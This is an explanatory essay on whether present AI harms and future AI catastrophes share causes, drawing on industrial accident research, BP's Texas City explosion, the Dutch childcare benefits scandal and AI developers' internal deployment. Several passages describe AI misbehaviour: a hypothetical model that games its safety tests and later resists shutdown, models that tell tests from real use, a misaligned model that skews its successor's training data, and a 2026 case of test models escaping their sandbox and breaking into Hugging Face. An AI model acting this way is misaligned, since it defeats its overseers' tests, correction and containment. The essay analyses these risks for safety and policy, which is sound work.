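# How present-day AI harms and AI catastrophes can share causes

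## What does it mean for present AI harms and catastrophes to share causes?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now sort benefit claims, rank patients for treatment, write software and talk with the public, and some of them cause harm by falsely accusing people of fraud, leaking private data or giving dangerous advice. Many researchers also fear that more capable systems could one day cause much greater harm, including human extinction. Two research communities formed around these concerns. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), AI ethics has prioritized fairness, accountability, transparency and immediate social effects, while AI safety has concentrated on technical robustness, alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend) and long-term threats to human existence.

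Whether present AI harms and catastrophes share causes matters mainly for deciding what to do about them. If a wrongful accusation today and a disaster in ten years would both result from organisations releasing unchecked AI systems, one reform would help against both. If the disaster would have an entirely different cause, a society could fix every AI harm it can see and be no safer from the disaster.

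### Harm, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Present-day harm means damage that AI systems are already doing to people or institutions. The OECD's 2024 paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. Its definition of an incident covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment, whether the AI system leads to it directly or indirectly.

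A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a whole society or larger, such as mass death or a lasting loss of self-government. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes the scale as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic risk", at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A single industrial accident could meet California's threshold with tens of thousands of times fewer deaths than Chin describes, so showing that AI could cause harm that meets the legal definition does not show that it could cause a catastrophe in the sense used here.

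An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity could not recover. Extinction is the obvious case, but Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, also count a permanent dystopia. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and describe permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, with no realistic way to regain influence over their future. They also insist that extinction needs a separate argument, because even an unprecedented global disaster would leave scattered populations in very different circumstances. Anyone who predicts that nobody survives has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

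### Four kinds of link

A small harm and a catastrophe can be connected in several ways. The most direct is a *common cause*, where one underlying condition produces both. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that language models, which generate text from patterns in a huge body of writing, produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what that writing contained. Bomb-making instructions are not a catastrophe, but instructions for making a pathogen could lead to one, and they would have the same cause.

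In *escalation*, the same failure recurs with a more capable system or higher stakes and does far more damage. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard many catastrophic risks as "scaled up" versions of familiar social harms. For example, the present-day harm of software distorting one election campaign would become a catastrophe if software permanently undermined democratic processes.

*Weakened defences* work less directly, because present harms reduce a society's ability to prevent or survive a later disaster. If people learn from convincing fakes to disbelieve recordings, they may ignore a genuine recording of an emergency.

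A *warning* is a small harm that reveals a cause of disaster early enough for someone to act on it. Hendrycks and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a robot arm to grasp a ball and judged its success through a single camera. The arm learned to place its hand between the lens and the ball, which looked like grasping. The only harm was a spoiled experiment, but it showed that training an AI on how its behavior looks can reward it for appearing to succeed when it hasn't.

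Drawn as arrows from cause to effect, the links look like this:

```
Common cause        condition --> harm
                    condition --> catastrophe

Escalation          failure + low stakes  --> harm
                    failure + high stakes --> catastrophe

Weakened defences   harm --> weaker defences --> catastrophe

Warning             condition --> harm --> discovery --> removal


of the condition
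```

A remedy for a present harm reduces the risk of catastrophe only if it acts on something that contributes to the catastrophe. Under a common cause, the harm itself does not contribute, so compensating the victims may be just but does not make the catastrophe less likely. Only changing the underlying condition does. Where harms weaken defences, repairing the harm also reduces the risk. In cases of escalation, engineers can fix the failure while it still does little damage, or institutions can keep systems that have it out of high-stakes uses. A harm that serves as a warning can help prevent a catastrophe if somebody reports it and traces it to its source. If a company quietly patches the symptom, the harm stops but the information about its cause is lost.

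### A hundred systems

Some invented numbers make the difference between these remedies easier to see. Take 100 AI systems, 40 of which their operators never tested. An untested system has a 10% chance of causing a harm and a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster; for a tested system the chances are 1% and 0.01%. The expected totals are:

- harms: 40 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.01 = 4.6
- disasters: 40 × 0.001 + 60 × 0.0001 = 0.046

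If the operators test all 100 systems, expected harms fall to 100 × 0.01 = 1.0 and expected disasters to 100 × 0.0001 = 0.010. Both drop by 78%, because testing a system makes both outcomes ten times less likely. If the operators instead leave the testing as it is but repair every harm quickly and in full, the victims are much better off, but expected disasters stay at 0.046 because the 40 untested systems are still running.

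The result depends on how the harms and disasters are causally linked. If each unrepaired harm also weakened society's defences enough to carry its own 1% chance of leading to a disaster, the 4.6 harms would add 4.6 × 0.01 = 0.046 expected disasters. That would double the total to 0.092, and repairing the harms would bring it back to 0.046.

A variant of the example keeps the same figures for harm but assumes that the tests cannot detect whatever causes disasters, so every system has a 0.1% chance of causing one, whether or not it is tested. Testing every system still cuts harms from 4.6 to 1.0, but expected disasters stay at 0.1. Someone who counted only the harms would think the programme had been very successful. Much of the disagreement about common causes is over whether real AI systems resemble the original example or this variant.

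### From two camps to two root causes

The idea began as a complaint that the field was divided. In a two-page commentary, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called it a mistake to separate work on immediate challenges, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, from work on less certain ones, such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. They gave each camp a reason to read the other's work. The research directions, policies and collaborations that people settle on now could shape long-term outcomes, and people focused on the present could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh thus linked early choices to later outcomes, but they did not yet claim that small harms and catastrophes share causes.

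In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Separating these shows that present-day systems can have very long-lasting effects, a possibility obscured by the division into two camps. Their examples include injustices from current algorithms that develop into irreversible inequality, and applications requiring large amounts of data that change what people expect of privacy.

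The specific claim that present harms and catastrophes share causes appeared in 2023, in Brauner and Chan's *Time* essay *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They were responding to the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Both were doctoral researchers who had helped gather signatures for a public statement on extinction risk, so they were defending their own work. They named two root causes.

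One root cause is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. Brauner and Chan give the example of an algorithm for allocating health care according to need. It used the cost of past care as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for need, and because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. The other root cause is competitive pressure combined with limited accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which went on to threaten and insult users, and the Dutch tax authority automated to improve efficiency, which led to wrongful fraud accusations.

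Brauner and Chan then consider where both causes could lead. Competition pushes organisations to replace human labour with AI, cut safety testing, prefer general systems over narrow ones that may be easier to control, and let systems act with less supervision. If AI comes to run key productive, managerial and military functions while its makers still cannot guarantee its behaviour, systems with goals at odds with humanity's could marginalise people or wipe them out.

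The argument relies on documented cases for present-day harms and on a forecast about AI capability for future catastrophes. Its two root causes also don't carry over equally well. Competitive pressure looks much the same in both settings, since someone gains by releasing early while someone else bears the risk. "We do not know how to make systems behave as intended" is a looser description. The designers of the health algorithm could have fixed it by choosing a better measure of need, but that fix would not work on a capable system that pursues goals of its own. Because a cause stated broadly enough will cover almost anything, a useful test is whether one remedy works in both settings.

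Brauner and Chan propose four:

- democratic oversight of computing power and data, including government monitoring of very large uses of computing power;
- audits of AI laboratories by independent third parties, with a standards body and agencies to enforce its standards;
- meaningful human oversight of critical decisions, and no use of AI in very-high-risk roles such as lethal autonomous weapons;
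- a shift of money from making systems smarter to making them safer and more transparent and to studying their social effects, with far more public funding for groups outside industry.

Democratic oversight and audits address the lack of accountability, and the shift in funding addresses the technical ignorance. Human oversight of decisions limits the damage a failure can do but removes neither cause. Brauner and Chan concede that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk, and claim only that the common causes leave much room for cooperation.

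A later paper, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), treats competitive pressure, accidents, corporate indifference and coordination failures as "risk amplifiers", which make every AI risk more likely and more severe but are not the origin of each. This claim is more modest than Brauner and Chan's and easier to defend, because it allows misuse and misalignment (a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend) to have separate origins.

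Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety study some of the same problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields and highlighted seven categories of risk that both address: opaque systems, badly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undocumented data, changes between training conditions and real use, and malicious use. Other concerns appeared almost entirely in one field, such as people having no way to contest an automated decision in ethics, and AI agents that collude or improve themselves in safety. Most of the papers (95.4%) did not engage with the other field in any depth. A shared topic is also weak evidence of a shared cause. For example, ethics papers on governance tend to address who is liable, while safety papers tend to address how to keep a system robust, and the answers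 may have little to do with each other.

### Causes that no present harm displays

Some catastrophes may depend on a factor absent from every harm so far. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, and hold that these "need not share the same causes or require the same safeguards." For instance, people can misuse a system that works exactly as its makers intended, so making it more reliable would not prevent the misuse. They also ask for separate evidence for each step from initial failure to final outcome. Proof that AI causes serious harm supports only the first step.

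The most likely missing ingredient is the ability to defeat correction. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that an oil spill is hard to clean up but does not resist the people cleaning it. An AI system with its own goals might resist, for example by copying itself in case someone shuts it down. They tell a story in which a company tests a new model for bias, for taking more power than its tasks require and for general good conduct, and retrains it until it passes, but the model learns only how to pass. It behaves well until shutting it down would be extremely costly, then pursues the goals it had all along. The company has no earlier harm to learn from and is wrongly reassured by its tests, as in the variant of the 100 systems where testing reduces harms but not disasters.

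This was mostly conjecture in 2023, but part of it had been observed by February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, the structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. This finding makes the story more plausible and warnings less dependable, but it also means that researchers can study part of what present systems supposedly lack. What they learn will help with later systems only if, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini put it, there is enough continuity between present and future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the plausibility of that premise to vary from case to case.

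Even if the final cause of a catastrophe is new, earlier causes can be the same ones behind present harms. Somebody has to build and release the system that resists correction, and they may release it in a hurry, with nobody outside the company able to object. Removing those conditions would make the catastrophe less likely, but the system's ability to defeat correction would still need its own remedy.

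Five conditions plausibly contribute to both small harms and large ones, whether the large ones come from a single failure or from many moderate harms that add up. Undisclosed use leaves nobody in a position to catch mistakes, because the people affected or those meant to oversee the system do not know about it or cannot examine it. Excessive data collection creates stores of personal information that thieves can exploit now and an oppressive government could exploit later. Claims that nobody can check let an unsafe product pass for a safe one, whether it is a tool sold to a hospital or one of the most capable models in the world. Concentrated control lets one supplier's fault affect all its customers at once, and lets a few people use the technology against everyone else. Training that rewards the wrong behavior produces chatbots that flatter their users, and may produce more capable systems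 that deceive them.

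## Do minor accidents and disasters share causes in other industries?

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can compare the causes of AI catastrophes with those of small AI harms. Factories, railways and refineries, however, have long records of both small and large accidents. Safety researchers have argued about whether the two have the same causes since H. W. Heinrich, an American insurance manager, published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. The book shaped workplace safety for the rest of the century.

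### Heinrich's two claims

Heinrich estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety manuals usually draw this 1:29:300 ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. He also claimed that accidents at all three levels have the same causes. Many managers concluded from these two claims that preventing common minor accidents would reduce rare serious ones in proportion.

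Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, argues that people on both sides of the debate have confused the claim that minor and serious accidents share causes with the claim that they occur in a fixed ratio. Her example is a level crossing where a driver tries to beat the train. How much harm follows depends on the train's speed, the type of vehicle and the number of passengers, none of which made the driver take the risk. Two crossings could therefore have very different ratios of deaths to narrow escapes even if every incident at both had the same cause. A steady ratio between two kinds of accident also doesn't show that they share causes. Ratios vary a lot in practice. Frank Bird, who analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies, found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage for every serious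 injury.

Heinrich supported the causal claim with a chart of about 50,000 accidents, in which the mix of causes looked similar at every level of severity. But he allowed only one immediate cause per accident, seems to have assigned them all himself, and did not check whether anyone else would have chosen the same ones. The chart appeared only in the first edition. Two later authors, who revised the book for its 1980 edition, rejected the idea of common causes outright. They noted, for instance, that electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of temporary disabilities.

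The ratio is also poorly supported. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, tried to find the original data and could not. He also noticed that the description of the 330 accidents changed between editions. In the first edition they "all have the same cause"; in the second they are accidents "of the same kind"; by the third they also involve the same person. Heinrich never explained the changes. By "major injury" he meant any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation official, which could be quite mild. The triangle therefore doesn't give a ratio of small accidents to deaths, although people cite it as one.

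### A test on the railways

None of this refutes the causal claim, which Wright tested properly. She collected 240 incidents from one British train company: 17 that killed or injured someone, 25 that only damaged property, and 198 near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. She coded every contributing cause she could identify, 750 in all, using a list of 21 factors that ranged from fatigue and inattention to equipment design and company culture. Because investigators dig deeper into serious accidents and find more causes, Wright compared each factor's share of the causes at each level of severity rather than raw totals.

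Two of the 21 factors came up too rarely to test, and 16 showed no significant difference. The other three were all more common in the serious accidents:

| Factor | Share of causes, deaths and injuries | Share of causes, near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based errors (misjudging an unfamiliar situation) | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| Training | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Procedures | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Wright concluded that the results give "qualified support" to the common-cause hypothesis, at least on the railways.

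That may be too generous. "No significant difference" means that a test didn't detect a difference, and with only 17 serious accidents a test can miss a large one. Suppose some factor made up 29 of the 572 near-miss causes (5%) and 8 of the 78 causes of deaths and injuries (10%). It would be twice as common in the serious accidents, but a standard chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.06, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the factor would count as "not different".

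Wright's actual cut-offs were stricter still, because she was running many tests and divided 0.05 by the number of tests in each group. For one group of eight factors, the cut-off was 0.006. Researchers make this correction to avoid false alarms, which makes sense when they hope to find a difference. Here the hypothesis was that there is no difference, and the correction made that easier to confirm. The difference in rule violations, for example, was significant at 0.05 but not at the corrected cut-off. To show that two sets of causes are alike, a researcher has to say in advance how big a difference would matter and then show that the data rule out a difference that big.

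The three differences Wright did find are also uncertain. All 17 serious accidents had gone to a formal inquiry with witnesses and experts, while more than half of the near misses came from confidential reports that nobody else could corroborate. She suspected that managers running inquiries were quicker to find fault with training and procedures because they already thought in those terms.

The study leaves the question fairly open. It makes it unlikely that near misses and serious accidents on this railway had entirely separate causes, but "inattention" is such a broad category that two incidents can both involve it and still need different remedies.

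### Fewer minor injuries, but not fewer serious ones

*The efficacy of industrial safety science constructs for addressing serious injuries* (Cooper, 2019), an opinion piece, uses official UK figures to compare injury trends between 1986 and 2018, while employers were adopting one safety programme after another. Temporary disabilities, meaning injuries that keep someone off work for several days, fell by about 66%, but deaths and serious injuries stayed flat, at an average of 24,000 a year.

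The reporting rules changed twice, which complicates the comparison. In 1996 the government introduced a single set of requirements for all workplaces, and injuries stopped falling after a six-year decline and stayed level for nine years. In 2012 it raised the threshold for reporting an injury from more than three days off work to more than seven, and reported temporary disabilities dropped by 29,000 within a year. Some of the 66% decline therefore reflects the change in reporting rules, although the decline had started more than twenty years earlier. Employers also reported some serious injuries as temporary ones. Cooper used counts instead of rates per worker because the employment figures before and after 2004/05 are not comparable, so a growing workforce could hide a fall in the risk to each person.

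American insurance figures show the same pattern, though. Manuele reports that between 1999 and 2003, the number of claims worth less than $2,000 fell about three times as steeply as the number worth $10,000 to $50,000, and about five times as steeply as the number worth more than $50,000.

Trends like these seem to tell us something about causes, although Wright would object that they only concern frequency. If small and serious injuries had all the same causes, and employers had removed those causes, both should have fallen. So either the causes differ to some extent, or employers prevented the small injuries without removing the shared causes, for example by handing out gloves. In either case, a manager can't count on preventing deaths by reducing cuts and sprains.

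Wright describes a proposal by the safety scientist Andrew Hale for reconciling the findings, which is to draw a separate triangle for each type of accident, so that near misses of one type are compared only with disasters of the same type. At a Dutch chemical plant, Hale found that almost all the injuries that led to lost working time happened during activities like walking around the site or using the stairs. Those injuries belong in a triangle with a bad fall at the top, and counting them is little help in estimating the chance of a toxic leak. Manuele calls the general common-cause claim a myth but makes a similar exception, saying that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when there is a source of high energy, such as live electrical equipment.

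### Texas City

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. It shows what can happen when a company tracks the wrong kinds of minor incidents. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, investigated the explosion and published its final report in 2007.

Workers were restarting a unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The level gauge showed the liquid falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm never went off. The tower overfilled, relief valves opened, and the liquid poured into a drum whose stack vented into the open air. The drum was a 1950s design with no flare to burn off escaping fuel. The liquid shot out of the stack, evaporated and formed a cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. Everyone who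 died was in or near temporary office trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

The measure BP watched most closely was the refinery's rate of reported injuries, which was at a record low and a third of the refining industry's, according to Loud (2016), a safety consultant. BP counted a death the same as an injury when calculating this rate, so the three deaths at the site in 2004 barely changed it. Loud adds that many of the victims had just returned from a lunch celebrating their safety record. Meanwhile, the CSB found that budget cuts had reduced training and staffing, and that BP kept equipment running until it failed. The federal workplace regulator focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left it less attention for rare disasters.

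Unlike slips and falls, some earlier small incidents were warning signs of the explosion. The same stack had released flammable material eight times before. Three of those releases appeared in no BP database, and only two led to a safety investigation. In the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of the gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. The CSB judged the fatal startup "more serious in degree but similar in kind" to the earlier ones.

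Schmitz, Reniers and Swuste (2021), in *Predicting major hazard accidents by monitoring their barrier systems*, go further and argue that BP could have foreseen the accident by tracking the state of its safeguards. Four alarms were meant to keep a full tower from leading to an overflowing drum, but all four relied on the same control-room operator to respond. Schmitz and colleagues knew in hindsight which safeguards to look at, so their analysis doesn't prove that someone in 2004 would have picked them out. The industry did adopt a more modest version of the idea in a 2010 standard, which has refineries track leaks, fires and failing safeguards separately from personal injuries, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025).

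### Three questions to ask about AI

These cases suggest three questions to ask whenever someone claims that a small AI harm and a possible catastrophe have a common cause.

1. *Is the mechanism the same?* A fall on the stairs and an exploding refinery may both reflect "poor safety", but the steps that lead to them have nothing in common. An overfilled tower and the explosion share nearly every step.
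2. *Would the same safeguard stop both?* An automatic cut-off on the tower would have prevented the earlier overfills as well as the fatal one. Handrails would have prevented neither.
3. *Does severity depend on something the small event does not show?* Nothing about the earlier overfills revealed that trailers full of people would one day stand beside the drum. If the answer is yes, the two events can still share a cause, but fixing it is not enough. Somebody also has to control whatever makes the outcome severe, in this case by moving the trailers.

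*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It distinguishes mistakes, where a system causes harm without realising it, from misuse by people and from misalignment, which it limits to cases where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. According to the paper, severe harm, on a scale that significantly harms humanity, is "significantly less likely" to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. A mistake involves no adversary trying to get around the safeguards, so ordinary engineering practices such as testing should work. Those practices already make severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although the paper acknowledges that this is partly because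 it sets the bar for severe harm so high.

Shah and colleagues give an example of a mistake in which an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance and overloads it. A blackout in one street and a blackout across a country could both start this way, and checking the agent's commands before they take effect would help prevent both. The severity depends on how much of the grid relies on that line, which a small blackout would not reveal. Shah and colleagues recommend measures that limit severity, such as keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes and releasing it in stages. Their low estimate seems reasonable if companies actually take those measures, but companies don't always follow their own safety rules. BP's rules required a safety review before startup and qualified supervision during it, and BP followed neither rule on the day of the accident.

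Mistakes and misalignment have much less in common. A chatbot may give a wrong answer because it lacks the right information, or because it has that information and is deceiving the user. The user may not be able to tell which, but the two failures have different mechanisms and need different safeguards. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities as a remedy for mistakes. Greater capability would not cure deception and could make it harder to catch. A developer's count of ordinary errors could therefore fall year after year, as BP's injury rate did, while the danger from misalignment stayed the same or grew. Because the mechanisms differ, AI incident reports need to record how a failure happened as well as how much harm it did.

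## How can undisclosed use of AI lead to wrongful decisions and to loss of oversight?

People call an AI system "opaque" for any of three reasons. An organisation may use the system without telling anyone. It may admit to using the system but refuse to let outsiders examine it. Or nobody, including the system's makers, may be able to explain why it produced a particular output, even if the organisation hides nothing.

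These problems can occur separately. A bank might tell an applicant that software turned down a loan but keep the software's rules secret, even if they would fit on one page. An open-weight model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are public, but someone could study the model for years without learning why it got one question wrong. The problems also need different remedies. A notice is enough to tell people that a system exists, but finding its faults takes someone independent with access to it. If nobody can explain the system's outputs, the only options are to do more research or to keep it away from decisions that people have a right to see justified.

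Undisclosed use covers hidden systems and systems that outsiders cannot examine. Unexplained outputs are a separate problem, but they make undisclosed use worse, as they did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance, and the tax authority recovers the money from anyone who turns out not to qualify. In 2013 the authority began using a risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says the model scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. The model could change how it worked based on past cases, without a programmer writing the change. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one of the categories the model used was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no".

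When an application received a high score, an official reviewed it. The official saw the score but not the reasons for it, so could not see that nationality had contributed. The authority then asked the parent for more documents without mentioning a model or explaining what looked wrong, and payments often stopped in the meantime. A parent who doesn't know that the authority doubts her working hours may send the childminder's invoices instead, and the authority will conclude that she has failed to prove her claim.

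Appeals rarely helped. Some parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. The courts accepted the authority's view that a parent who could not account for part of the costs had no right to any of the benefit, so someone who had received €12,000 and lacked proof of a few hundred could owe all of it. Officials also refused standard payment plans to parents they had labelled as acting deliberately or with gross negligence.

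The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, mostly from low-income families and disproportionately from ethnic minorities, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Correction was slow. In 2017 the National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of about 230 families and recommended compensation. The highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019. A parliamentary committee published a highly critical report in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later, at least seven years after the model came into use.

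Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a list of questions and answers for Dutch readers, calls the algorithm a small but important part of the scandal. That is more accurate than Amnesty's press release, which presents the false accusations as a result of the algorithm. Many families came under suspicion without the algorithm, because a fraud team investigated their childcare agency and treated its customers as suspects. And the law, as officials and judges interpreted it, left parents with ruinous debts over a missing receipt. Under a milder rule, a parent with an unfairly high score would have had to send in some paperwork and perhaps repay a few hundred euros.

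The model affected who came under suspicion, and its effect was discriminatory. Secrecy made every other fault last longer, because parents could not challenge a nationality category they had never heard of, and each family could assume its own case was an isolated mistake.

### AI at work inside its developers

In internal deployment, a developer uses its own AI models inside the company, often before or without releasing them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that developers will use the most advanced future systems internally first. They reason that skilled AI researchers are a developer's scarcest resource, and that a model that does researchers' work speeds up development of the next model, out of sight of competitors and outside overseers. A company might therefore keep its best system to itself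 for a long time, perhaps permanently.

Part of this forecast has come true. In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of Google DeepMind's Gemini models, revealed that AI agents there control a share of the laboratory's computing budget. The agents decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini and carry them out, according to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026). Kavukcuoglu added that people can still see the agents' reasoning and that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, was still far away. Two days later, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

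Both statements can be true, since AI may contribute a great deal while people remain in charge. But outsiders have little evidence to judge whether they are, because DeepMind has not said how much of its computing power the agents control or which experiments they run. The public learned of the arrangement from a podcast.

A path from there to disaster would at first resemble the Dutch case. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write the software that selects training data for its successor. The model has a subtle fault, or is misaligned and writes the software to favour data that will give the successor the same aims. Outsiders cannot object, because they do not know the model exists. The company's staff might notice the problem, but they are busy, the model's work is usually good, and any delay would help a rival. So the company trains the successor on the selected data, then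 uses the successor to write the next round of software, including some of the tests meant to catch such faults.

Delay does more damage in a laboratory than it did in the Netherlands, because later work builds on earlier work. Each extra year of the benefits scandal harmed more families, but one family's debt did not cause another's. If two new projects rely on the faulty software, two more rely on each of those, and so on for five rounds, 62 projects depend on it (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). The real number could be much smaller, because engineers often replace old tools. The kind of fault could also matter more than the number of projects. A bug in one program is easy to remove once someone finds it, while an unwanted aim shared by several generations of models may be hard even to recognise.

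Nobody has documented this whole sequence, but an incident in July 2026 illustrates some of its early steps. During internal tests at OpenAI, AI models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI revealed its role five days after Hugging Face made the attack public, although no law required OpenAI to do so. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models undergoing tests ran on a system the company did not monitor by default.

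According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity, and models had behaved unexpectedly in the same test environment in May and again in early July. Like the earlier releases from the stack at Texas City, these were small events that people could learn from, but only OpenAI could see them. The immediate damage was limited, though, and OpenAI did eventually detect and investigate the behaviour. The incident is evidence that an internal model can harm outsiders who do not know it exists, but not that faults have built up unseen from one generation of models to the next.

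### What developers disclose

Two research projects have measured how much AI developers tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. (A foundation model is a large general model that people build other products on.) One indicator is whether a company discloses the five largest government contracts that use its flagship model. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

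The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. The averages also varied widely by topic:

| Topic | What companies have to reveal | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream mitigations | Safeguards for businesses and developers that use the model | 75% |
| Acceptable use | What users may and may not do, and how the company enforces this | 69% |
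| Risks | Which risks the company considered, and who tested for them | 32% |
| Impact | Which products, businesses and governments use the model | 29% |
| Usage data | How much people use the model, where and for what | 25% |
| Data properties | The size and make-up of the training data | 15% |

So companies explain fairly well which uses of a model they prohibit, but say little about how customers actually use it. This matters in cases like the Dutch one, because people may never find out that software is judging their claims if neither the supplier nor the public body announces it.

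The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop is weak evidence that companies became much more secretive within a year, because the researchers replaced or changed most of the questions. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the rest became stricter. Participation is better evidence that companies became less open. According to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% of those contacted in 2025.

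For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public sources for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A second person reviewed every entry, and developers had four weeks to send corrections. The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact (56%).

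For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that it is an AI. They did not test how the agents behave, so some of the 21 may identify themselves anyway. But six agents use technical identifiers that make their web traffic resemble a person's browsing. Companies that sell agent-building software to businesses generally leave disclosure to the customer. If a tax authority used such software to build a claims checker, the authority would be responsible for telling parents that an AI was checking their claims.

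Neither index provides much information about internal deployment. Staufer and colleagues left out products that companies use only internally. Wan and colleagues scored each company on one flagship model, and none of their 100 indicators measures how much of the developer's own research or code the model produces. A company could score 100 and still have a more capable, unannounced model running its experiments.

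### How alike are the two cases?

The mechanism is partly the same in a benefits office and an AI laboratory. Both rely on a system that outsiders cannot check and that insiders have reasons not to examine closely. But the Dutch parents knew from their letters and debts that something had gone wrong, and they complained for years, though secrecy kept them from finding out why. A fault in a laboratory's internal model may have no victims until the damage is severe, so secrecy could keep anyone from noticing the harm.

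A letter giving reasons would have helped Dutch parents a great deal, but it would do nothing about a misaligned research model, which does not send decisions to individuals. An independent examiner with full access could help in both cases, but more in the Dutch one, where reading the benefits model's list of inputs would have been enough to find the nationality category. In the research model, the examiner would have to infer misalignment from behaviour, and a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during the examination. Access alone therefore does not solve the laboratory's additional problem of unexplained outputs.

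Severity also depends on factors that no one could learn about from the Dutch scandal, such as how capable the internal model is, what it can access, and how much later work relies on it. Whether or not a developer tells the public anything, it could limit all of these, for instance by having people approve changes to training data. Telling the public would not make up for failing to limit them.

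Undisclosed use contributes to both kinds of harm by giving faults in a system more time to do damage. It does not create the faults. It did not put nationality into the benefits model and would not give a research model unwanted aims. The extra time is likely to do more damage where each system helps to build the next.

### Disclosure without power

A sceptic might still doubt that disclosure achieves much, and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI, supports that doubt. It took a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half appeared to have earned $500 in every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully reported no income and claimed benefits. The government then demanded the benefits back. Amnesty International's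 *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* says the scheme indiscriminately issued erroneous debts to people who were already disadvantaged.

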